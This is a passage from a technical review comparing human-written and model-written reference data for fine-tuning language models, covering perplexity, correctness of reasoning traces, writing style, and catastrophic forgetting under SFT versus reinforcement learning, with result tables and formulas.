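The usual explanation at the time was that models write out more steps than people do. GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 180 tokens against 129 for human answers on GSM8K, and 329 against 163 on algebra. Ren and colleagues proposed familiarity as a further cause, because the model-written answers also had much lower perplexity under the model being trained. This difference in perplexity seems to be general. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared human passages with model-written counterparts in 12 text collections and found that the model-written passages had lower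 perplexity under Qwen3-8B in all 12.

To separate detail from familiarity, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude produce several versions of the references. These are the results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K:

| References | Average tokens | Perplexity | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 129 | 4.54 | 43.4 |
| Human solutions reworded by GPT-4 | 157 | 4.77 | 47.1 |
| Human solutions expanded by GPT-4, original wording kept | 315 | 2.59 | 50.6 |
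| GPT-4's own step-by-step answers | 283 | 2.27 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4's own direct answers | 180 | 2.35 | 59.7 |
| Human solutions reworded by Claude | 160 | 2.90 | 61.4 |
| Claude's own direct answers | 156 | 2.36 | 58.6 |

Length can't explain the gap. The expanded human solutions were much longer than GPT-4's direct answers, yet Mistral scored 9 points lower with them.

Perplexity doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy either. The expanded solutions were nearly as predictable as GPT-4's direct answers. GPT-4's rewording raised accuracy by almost 4 points even though perplexity went up slightly. Claude's rewording gave the best result in the table, ahead of Claude's own answers, which had lower perplexity. Claude was told to keep the logic of the human solutions, so their reasoning was probably not the problem. It is less clear why Claude's rewording helped so much more than GPT-4's.

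A cleaner test of wording used only GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 paraphrased each answer, and the researchers put the version with lower perplexity in one training set and the version with higher perplexity in another. On GSM8K, Mistral scored 60.0% after training on the low-perplexity set and 54.7% after training on the high-perplexity set. On algebra the scores were 30.3% and 23.1%, and on ECQA they differed by only 2 points. Wording alone can therefore affect scores a good deal, although a paraphrase may also make a calculation less clear, which would exaggerate the effect.

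The high-perplexity GSM8K set had a perplexity of 5.58, higher than that of the human solutions, but training on it still gave a score 11 points higher than training on them. With the paraphrases, Mistral lost about a third of the advantage it gained from GPT-4's answers on GSM8K and about three-quarters of it on algebra. Something other than low perplexity in GPT-4's answers must therefore account for much of the GSM8K result.

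Ren and colleagues also ran the experiment without the stronger model. They had Mistral restate the human solutions, showing it two of its own correct answers as a guide to style, and kept only the versions with the right final answer.

| Task | Share of rewrites kept | Human references, accuracy % | Mistral's rewrites | Mistral's own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.7% | 43.4 | 51.0 | 44.9 |
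| MATH algebra | 24% | 20.6 | 19.6 | 25.7 |
| ECQA | 91.2% | 68.0 | 69.0 | 58.6 |

The algebra rewrites came from only about 240 problems. Trained on the human solutions to the same problems, Mistral scored 17.4%, slightly lower than with the rewrites. The researchers report no matched comparison for GSM8K, where the filter removed a quarter of the references, so part of the 7.6-point gain there could come from the choice of problems.

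The ECQA row shows the clearest advantage of human text over a model's own output. Training on Mistral's own answers, filtered for the right option, gave a score 9 points lower than training on the human explanations. When the researchers read the data, they found many cases where the model had picked the right option for a bad reason. Human explanations are valuable where checking the final answer does not catch poor reasoning.

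In another variant, GPT-4 corrected the trained model's own attempts with as few changes as possible. For Mistral, these corrected attempts were shorter than GPT-4's own answers and had lower perplexity (2.47 against 3.81, averaged over the five datasets). Training on them gave better results on HumanEval (40.9% against 36.5%) and slightly better results on algebra, but worse results on GSM8K and ECQA, so low perplexity is not the only thing that matters.

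### Traces with right and wrong answers

Chandra and colleagues asked whether it could matter more for training responses to be close to the model's own output than to be correct. They compared human solutions with reasoning traces (the written steps that lead to an answer) from a stronger model, usually Gemma-2-27B. For each problem they sampled 64 traces, then randomly picked one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, where available. For MATH this produced 5,809 right-answer and 6,076 wrong-answer traces, compared with 7,500 human solutions. The GSM8K sets had 594 examples each and the MBPP sets 354. A "wrong" MBPP program compiled but failed at least one test.

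They added a puzzle called Countdown, for which no human solutions exist. The player has to reach a target number using each given number once. For example, the player can make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86 with (86 − 50) + 63 − 42.

The table gives the best test accuracy each model reached during ten epochs of training. The "untrained" column gives the better of two results, one with no worked examples in the prompt and one with four.

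| Task | Model trained | Untrained | Human | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | – | 30 | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 22 | 23 | – |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 56 | 52 | 53 | – |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 38 | 40 | – |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | 58 | 59 | – |
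| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69 | 70 | 70 | 69 | – |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40 | 49 | 43 | 45 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28 | 47 | 45 | 46 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | 36 | 16 | – |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | – | 38 | 21 | – |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | – | 34 | 18 | – |

Training the Gemma and Llama models on traces with wrong answers gave better results than training them on correct human solutions, on all three tasks that had human solutions. The largest gap was 20 points, for Llama on GSM8K. As in Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on human solutions barely changed the scores. On MATH and GSM8K, Llama trained on them did no better than Llama without this training but with four examples in the prompt.

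Qwen2.5-1.5B is the exception in mathematics. It did best on MATH when trained on human solutions, and training on traces from much larger Qwen models at best matched that result. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the model was already saturated with such problems. Its pretraining data may also have included the MATH solutions, in which case they would not be far from its own output. Both explanations apply less well to MBPP, where training on model-written code beat training on human-written code by 19 points.

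The two sets of traces differ less than the labels "right" and "wrong" suggest. The researchers read ten traces of each kind from Gemma-2-27B and found unsound reasoning in four of the right-answer traces and only minor faults in six of the wrong-answer traces. On a problem about choosing courses, one trace counted the same combinations repeatedly and reached the correct total of 9 by luck. Another used the right approach but miscounted two cases and got 15, and a model can learn at least as much from this trace as from the first.

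That kind of partial credit is less likely in Countdown, because every operation has to be exact. Training on right-answer traces gave about twice the accuracy on Countdown as training on wrong-answer traces from the same writer, with the same number of examples.

### Close to the model but wrong

Wrong-answer traces contain a lot of correct work, so training on them can't show what closeness to the model's own output achieves without correctness. Chandra and colleagues therefore had Gemma-2-27B write solutions to the MATH problems that were wrong throughout. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed these solutions with right-answer traces in different proportions and trained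 Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

| Training references | Starting loss | Best accuracy on MATH, % |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 0.86 | 17 |
| Right-answer traces | 0.57 | 23 |
| Wrong-answer traces | 0.58 | 19 |
| 25% wholly flawed | 0.55 | 18 |
| 50% wholly flawed | 0.59 | 14 |
| 75% wholly flawed | 0.58 | 12 |
| 100% wholly flawed | 0.59 | 8 |

Closeness to the model is not enough on its own to make a solution good training data. The wholly flawed solutions were about as close to the model as the right-answer traces, with starting losses of 0.59 and 0.57. Accuracy was 8% after training on the flawed solutions and 23% after training on the right-answer traces, so correctness made a difference of 15 points at about the same distance. Training on the flawed solutions also gave accuracy 9 points lower than training on the human solutions, which were much further from the model, and 4 points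 lower than the untrained model reached without any examples.

The experiment also shows how many flawed solutions a training set close to the model's own output can contain before it does worse than a correct but more distant one. A close set with a quarter of its solutions wholly flawed did about as well as the human-written set, and one with half of them flawed did worse. This break-even point applies to one small model and one writer, and a better set of human solutions would change it.

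### Other explanations for the gap

In most of these comparisons, the model-written text comes from a much stronger model, which may explain things better. Chandra and colleagues removed that advantage by also training each model on traces it had written itself. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B's gain over training on human solutions shrank from 6 points to 2 when it used its own right-answer traces, though it had solved only 1,295 of the problems. With its own wrong-answer traces it scored 15%, lower than with human solutions. Llama-3.1-8B still did better with its own traces, scoring 23% with right-answer traces and 20% with wrong-answer ones, against 19% with human solutions. These results still support training on right-answer traces, but the claim that wrong-answer traces beat human solutions depends heavily on a stronger model having written them.

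The ranking of datasets can also depend on the choice of score. Chandra and colleagues report the best test accuracy during training, which favours datasets whose results vary widely. For Llama on MATH, Gemma-2-27B's wrong-answer traces gave a higher best accuracy than the human solutions (23% against 19%) but a lower average (15% against 17%). For Gemma-2-2B, the ranking is the same by either measure.

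Random variation in training is a smaller concern for Gemma-2-2B. Over five runs with different random seeds, the averages were 16.2% for human solutions, 18.3% for wrong-answer traces and 22.3% for right-answer traces, with standard deviations below 1 point. The order also held in five of the six combinations of batch size and learning rate, and in the sixth the two kinds of trace tied. But every run used the same 500 test problems, so the lead of wrong-answer traces over human solutions, about 2 points, amounts to only about ten problems. The lead of right-answer traces over human solutions, about 6 points, is much more reliable.

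The paraphrasing experiment should isolate the effect of distance best, because it keeps the human solution's logic and changes only the words. It raised Gemma-2-2B from 17% to 20% on MATH and gave Gemma-2-9B its best result. Yet perplexity fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop of about 0.03 in the loss per token, while the gap in starting loss between human solutions and right-answer traces was 0.29. The paraphrases therefore covered about a tenth of the distance but brought half of the gain. This comparison is rough because the two measurements don't quite match, since a loss of 0.86 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.4.

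Paraphrasing probably helped for reasons besides bringing the responses closer to the model's own output. In Chandra and colleagues' printed example, the paraphrase ends with a "Final Answer" line in the format the test prompt specifies, which the human original lacks. The paraphrase also explains a little more. On MBPP, paraphrasing raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 28% to 46%, although the instructions were to preserve each program's exact logic. The gain is so large that I suspect the layout of the human code mattered more than any deeper difference from the model's output.

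### Longer human solutions and a larger model

Human solutions to school problems are terse, and the models above have at most 13 billion parameters. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) avoided both weaknesses in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They recruited former mathematics competitors to solve 50 hard problems and write down their thinking in great detail. The solutions were about 3,000 tokens long. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-32B on these solutions and tested it on 256 competition problems, sampling 64 answers to each.

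The volunteers revised the solutions three times. First they added labelled phases, including a "But wait..." for obstacles. Next they added simple special cases, as a teacher might. Finally they put the steps in the order a person might discover them. They did this because people tend to write up a solution after finding it and state conclusions before reasons.

| Training references | Number | Average tokens | Average accuracy, % | Accuracy of most common answer, % |
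|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (worked examples in the prompt) | – | – | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| Human solutions, four versions | 50 | 2,679–3,171 | 3.9–5.5 | 10.9–15.2 |
| Human solutions edited by a model, two versions | 50 | 1,367–2,591 | 7.8–10.0 | 15.6–18.0 |
| Solutions from an ordinary chat model | 2,499–4,953 | 1,162–1,214 | 11.5–12.3 | 14.5–14.8 |
| Traces from QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
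| QwQ traces with wrong answers | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2 | 33.6 |

QwQ-32B-Preview is a reasoning model, trained to explore and check at length before answering. Training on fifty of its traces gave a score of 19.3%, while training on the human solutions gave about the same score as prompting the model being trained with examples. None of the three revisions of the human solutions helped. Their length can't explain the gap, because QwQ traces averaging 2,421 tokens, shorter than any of the human versions, still gave 19.7%. Removing the ten most common phrases like "but wait" from the QwQ traces made almost no difference (18.7%).

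Du and colleagues suspect that inconsistent style was part of the problem, because several people wrote the human solutions. The last column offers some support for this. When the researchers took the most common of the 64 answers, the human-trained models did nearly as well as those trained on thousands of chat-model solutions, so they could often reach the right answer but did so inconsistently. Fifty examples by several writers may be too few for a model to learn one consistent approach.

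The experiment fits the idea that distance from the model's own output matters, since QwQ comes from the same Qwen family as the model being trained, but it doesn't test that idea because the researchers did not measure perplexity. The human and QwQ traces also differ in more than distance. The volunteers were probably better mathematicians than QwQ, but people reconstruct their reasoning afterwards, while QwQ's traces record an actual search for the answer. The result also depends on which model is trained, because the same QwQ traces did not turn the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 into reasoning models.

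Replacing human-written references with a strong model's may still leave a mismatch with the output of the model being trained. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports that in early experiments, traces from a strong teacher could conflict with the model's way of reasoning, so the developers regenerated traces to match it. *Weasel* (2026), on agents that operate websites, similarly reports that training on expert traces from another model or from annotators sometimes made a reasoning model worse. The researchers kept the experts' actions and had the model write its own reasons for them.

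### Where human text has the advantage

All the comparisons so far score a final answer or a program. A reader judging a story cares about the wording, so replacing a person's words with a model's can remove what the developer wants to teach.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers from graduate writing programmes competed with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from a prompt with examples, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of blind comparisons. After the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the models' writing in 62%. Lay judges preferred the models' writing in both cases. In a similar earlier study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), fine-tuning raised the odds of an expert choosing the model's text as closer to the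 author's style from 0.16 to 8.16 times the odds of choosing the human's.

These large effects show that models learn something from training on human text that they don't get from a prompt with examples. They don't show that human text is better training data than model-written text, because neither comparison included a model fine-tuned on machine imitations of the same authors. Such imitations would be an unpromising substitute, since they would have to come from the prompted models whose writing the experts had rejected.

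Variety is another reason to use human text. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared human and model-written stories for the same Reddit writing prompts and found that the human stories were consistently less alike. Du and colleagues suggest that uniform references may be an advantage in mathematics, but in fiction they would teach the model to write similar stories.

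Human text is also hard to replace when the target is what people think or how they write. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written survey answers about how drone operators should handle personal data. Nearly 30% of human respondents wanted their data deleted, compared with 11% in the model-written answers. The typical human answer had 12 words and one theme, while the typical model answer had 31 words and four themes. A model trained on the model-written answers to predict public opinion would learn the wrong opinions, even if it learned them easily.

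Classifiers that sort users' requests by purpose show a similar but smaller effect. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), classifiers trained on synthetic requests were 86% to 93% as accurate as those trained on human-annotated data. This result is only indirect evidence about reference responses, because it concerns the inputs a model has to recognise.

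SFT on good human text does not always teach a model to write like it. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 25,000 well-rated human stories from Reddit. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, preferred the model's stories to human ones less often than before fine-tuning. The model's stories also moved further from human ones in features such as genre, tone and pacing. They resembled human stories on the surface but lost coherence and fell into loops. The researchers attribute this to errors that build up when the model continues its own text.

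In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, Rosmine (2026) reports much the same for Qwen3 models trained on 185,000 human web texts. With cautious sampling, 53% of the 14-billion-parameter model's texts had three sentences in a row starting with the same word, compared with 17% of the human texts. Freer sampling removed the repetition but put stray foreign characters into 36% of the texts. Rosmine sells a competing training method, so this is weaker evidence, though it agrees with the Reddit experiment.

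Chakrabarty and Dhillon may have succeeded with whole books partly because each model learned from a single author, whereas the Reddit stories and web texts came from thousands of people. If human references are hard to learn from because their style is inconsistent, a developer might do better with many references from one good writer than with a few from each of many writers. None of these studies varied the number of writers while holding everything else fixed.

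Damani and colleagues got better results from the same human stories by changing the training method. They trained a second model to distinguish summaries of human stories from summaries of the first model's stories. They then rewarded the first model when a judge preferred its story to a human one, with a larger reward the more human the second model rated the story's summary. The first model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Reinforcement learning with the judge alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

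They found the same pattern in bug fixing, using 22,000 human corrections to Python programs. SFT on these corrections taught Qwen2.5-7B to make small edits, as programmers do, but barely improved its ability to fix bugs. Rewarding it only for passing tests improved the fixes, but it rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. With both signals, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed close to human size. The human references were a good guide to what a programmer would accept, but the model learned to fix bugs mainly from the tests.

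## How training on distant references erodes other abilities

Most comparisons of human-written and model-written references score a model on the task it was trained on. But fine-tuning on one task can lower the model's scores on others. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

### Gains and losses

Chen and colleagues measure forgetting with two numbers. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be a model's accuracy before and after training, $\tau$ the target task, and $k = 1, \dots, M$ the other tasks:

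$$\text{gain} = A_1(\tau) - A_0(\tau) \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big[A_0(k) - A_1(k)\big]$$

If a model goes from 40% to 55% on the target task, from 70% to 64% on a second task and from 50% to 48% on a third, the gain is 15 points and the average drop is 4. The average can hide a large loss on one task. A lower score doesn't prove that the ability is gone. In earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt brought back abilities that seemed lost.

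*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on human-written references. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models on the human solutions in MBPP and MATH, and on the models' own correct answers to the same kinds of problem. They then tested the models on programming, mathematics, database queries and science questions. The table gives changes as a percentage of the starting score, so a fall from 50 to 40 counts as −20%.

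| Model and training task | Human references: target | Human references: other tasks | Own answers: target | Own answers: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −2.2 | −34.7 | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −17.8 | −14.1 | +9.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −21.8 | −38.2 | +5.7 | −8.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −22.8 | −36.7 | +9.1 | −1.7 |

The human solutions were further from the models' own output. On MBPP, their average perplexity under Llama was 4.83, compared with 1.16 for Llama's own answers. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, explains much of the damage. Cutting it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ reduced Llama's performance drop on other tasks after training on human MBPP solutions from 34.7% to 1.6%, and its score on the target task rose by 1.3% instead of falling. Training on the model's own answers did not require the lower rate. A developer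 who has only human references can probably avoid most of the forgetting by lowering the learning rate, if a small gain on the target task is enough.

### Drift from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and with reinforcement learning (RL), varying the training settings, and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. RL improved the language models on the new task with almost no loss on six benchmarks of older abilities. SFT improved them only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, which were largest when the new task was mathematics. On chemistry,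 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off as the 3-billion one.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model $p_0$ and the fine-tuned model $p_\theta$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

A reference's distance is how far it is from what the model would write before training, while drift is how much training changes the model. Distant references tend to cause drift, but very gentle training on them may cause little. A developer can estimate drift during training without any data from the older tasks.

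The researchers tested the idea most thoroughly on a toy problem. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), with a single curve fitting both SFT and RL. The reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, drift explained 71%.

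The toy problem also shows how a correct reference can be a costly one. Take an image of a 4, and suppose the starting network gives a probability of 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to each of the other four even labels, and 0.1 to the odd labels together. Let $S$ be the set of correct labels. For any distribution $q$ that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p_0(S)$$

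The last term is fixed, and the first is zero only if $q$ is the starting distribution with the wrong labels removed and the rest scaled up. The smallest possible change is therefore $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$. Labelling every even image "0" is just as correct, but learning to do so moves the network by $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$.

The same arithmetic applies to text. If a model solves the cookie problem 60% of the time, removing its wrong answers changes the model by $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. If the model gives one person's solution a probability of one in a trillion, learning to produce exactly that solution every time would change it by 27.6. SFT rarely goes that far, but it moves the model in that direction.

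When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the toy network by SFT on labels from the correct distribution closest to the network's own, it forgot less than it did under RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. In this setting, forgetting depended on which correct references were used, rather than on SFT itself.

RL stays close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own samples. To test this explanation, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task. An on-policy method that trained only on the model's correct samples forgot as little as full RL, while an off-policy method that also penalised wrong answers behaved like SFT. They also prove, for an idealised model, that RL converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. The proof concerns $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$, the opposite direction from the KL divergence that best predicts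 forgetting, so it supports the general idea that RL stays close to the starting model more than it supports that exact measure.

None of this explains why drift on one task damages performance on another. The damage appears inside the model as well as in its scores. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, using RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise finds that the model learned science questions faster with SFT than with RL, but that SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits behind its existing abilities.

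### On-policy data against other explanations

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with different tasks and models. Their target tasks were IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as word limits), MMLU and the Countdown puzzle. For each target, they measured the drop on the other two tasks and on MATH and two sets of safety prompts. The table shows the results for their larger models, in points.

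| Model | Method | IFEval gain | IFEval drop | MMLU gain | MMLU drop | Countdown gain | Countdown drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 | 2.9 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
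| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT gave the largest gains on IFEval, so a developer who cares mostly about instruction following might accept Qwen's drop of 5.6 points. On the other targets, the losses were larger than the gains.

The researchers also tested two differences between RL and SFT other than their training data. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. GRPO also weights each answer by how it compares with others to the same prompt. REINFORCE, an older algorithm without this step, learned less than GRPO but forgot about as little in most cases. Its smaller gains alone can't explain why it forgot so little. On Countdown, REINFORCE and SFT gave Qwen similar gains (11.9 and 10.4 points), but performance on other tasks rose by 0.1 points with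 REINFORCE and fell by 29.2 with SFT.

The SFT references in this experiment came from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rather than from people, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. In *RL's Razor*, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics references and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones. Both papers therefore show that references from another source cause more forgetting than on-policy RL, but not that human references are worse than a strong model's.

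### One mode or several

Chen and colleagues use a simulation to show when SFT is not the safer choice for keeping old abilities, even though forward KL penalises neglect heavily. Each response is a single number, and the model is made up of bell curves. Old abilities correspond to a curve centred on −3 and the new task to one centred on 3.5. They measure forgetting as the loss of overlap with the old curve, on a scale from 0 to 1.

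In the first version, the model is a single bell curve, or mode, that initially covers the old abilities. It can reach the new task only by stretching or moving. When it had gained 0.9 of overlap with the new task's curve, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old abilities' curve under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. Forward KL stretches the model's curve, which leaves slightly more of it in place.

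In the second version, the model has two modes, with 75% of its probability in a curve at −3.5 and 25% in a spare curve at 0.5. Training with reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new task and left the old task's curve largely intact. Training with forward KL achieved the same gain on the new task but lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old one.

That loss comes from the way training shifts weight between the two curves. At the start, a reference at 3.5 is about two million times more likely to come from the spare curve than from the old one, so the targets for their weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. Suppose a softmax sets the weights. The gradient on its logits is again the prediction minus the target, which is 0.75 − 0 for the old curve and 0.25 − 1 for the spare one. Each reference therefore lowers the old curve's weight, although nothing in it contradicts the old abilities. The weights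 have to add up to 1, so the old curve loses whatever the spare one gains, and the references include no examples of the old tasks that would raise its weight again.

The second version is closer to a language model, which has many modes, but it is still only an analogy. The result also depends on the settings. At a lower learning rate, training with forward KL did not reach the new task. When the new task was further from the spare curve, training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting, so on-policy training may not prevent forgetting when a task is far beyond a model's current abilities.

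### Correct answers from the starting model

If distance alone caused forgetting, training a model on its own correct answers would not erode its other abilities. Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling five answers per prompt from the starting model, keeping the correct ones and training on them for two epochs. The table shows the average drop on other tasks for the two smaller models.

| Model and target task | Own correct answers, sampled once | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
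|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

In three of the six cases, the model forgot more after training on its own answers than after training on the larger model's. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then fell short on the target task even when trained for more epochs.

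These results are also evidence against a general rule that more drift means more forgetting. Across the small models, tasks and methods, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. Training Qwen on the larger model's MMLU answers caused three times as much drift as training it on its own (9.2 against 3.0), but slightly less forgetting. Drift distinguishes RL from SFT well, but it is less reliable for predicting which of two sets of SFT references will cause more forgetting.

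Thinking Machines reports that training Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered samples made it worse at following instructions at any practical learning rate, even though such training should change nothing on average. Thinking Machines suggests that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates move the model a little. The stored samples then no longer match the updated model's distribution, and the error accumulates.

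Training on fresh samples from the model itself mostly prevents this forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models generate new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT on those answers matched or beat the accuracy on the target task reached with the larger model's references, and it caused mild forgetting or none. Training on answers saved from an RL run also caused only slightly more forgetting than RL itself.

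Wu, Tam and colleagues found much less harm from training on a single batch of the model's own answers. They updated only a small add-on to the weights (LoRA), and their gains on the target task were modest, so their models may have changed less. Either way, replacing human references with one batch of model output doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its other abilities.

### Which abilities a model loses

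Skills learned in post-training seem to be the most easily lost. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on new documents rather than reference responses. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost nearly 15 points on instruction following and over 25 on mathematics, while its scores on tests of broad knowledge barely changed. The more a skill had improved between the pretrained and chat versions of a model, the more it later declined, with a correlation of about 0.9. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning pushes a chat model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

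That would explain why training on another model's text sometimes does no harm. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The model's average on three tests outside mathematics rose from 40.6% to 51.3%. A base model has few chat skills to lose, and part of the rise may come from learning how to answer test questions. The solutions were also fairly close to the model's own output, since it gave their tokens an average probability of 71%, compared with 76% for its own samples.

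On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting either. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, on-policy fine-tuning eroded other abilities about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. *Denser neq Better* reports that on-policy self-distillation can still cause forgetting. According to *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models avoided forgetting only when on-policy RL was combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA. *CFA* (2026) finds that RL causes little loss in text-only models but severe losses in models that also process images.

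### Confident conflicts

Drift is a property of whole responses, but a few tokens may cause most of the damage to other abilities. Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to confident conflicts, which are reference tokens that have low probability under the model because its low-entropy prediction strongly favours a different token. The model's own samples contain hardly any of these tokens.

Their method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), multiplies each token's loss by a weight based on entropy:

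$$L_{\text{EAFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde H_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \tilde H_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}$$

Here $H_t^{\text{top-20}}$ is the entropy over the model's 20 most likely tokens. The weight is near 0 if the model puts almost all its probability on one token and near 1 if it spreads its probability evenly over the 20.

Suppose a model gives the reference's token a probability of 0.01 at each of two positions. At the first, it gives 0.97 to one other token and 0.01 to each of two more. At the second, it divides the remaining 0.99 equally among 19 others.

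| | Sure of another token | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Entropy | 0.17 | 2.97 |
| EAFT weight | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| EAFT loss | 0.26 | 4.57 |

Standard SFT pushes the reference token's logit up by 0.99 at both positions. EAFT keeps about an eighteenth of that push at the first position and almost all of it at the second.

Diao and colleagues argue that conflicts do more damage because they produce very large gradients, but the gradients with respect to the logits differ only modestly. Their length is 1.39 at the first position and 1.02 at the second, because at the first SFT also has to push down a single strong rival. If conflicts are much more harmful than this difference suggests, the cause must be how the model's weights produce its confident predictions.

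A pilot experiment gives more direct evidence. When the researchers excluded tokens in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability from the loss, forgetting nearly disappeared. They also compared standard SFT with EAFT on several models. "General" is the average of MMLU, IFEval and a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

| Training task and model | Target: before | SFT | EAFT | General: before | SFT | EAFT |
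|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Mathematics, GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
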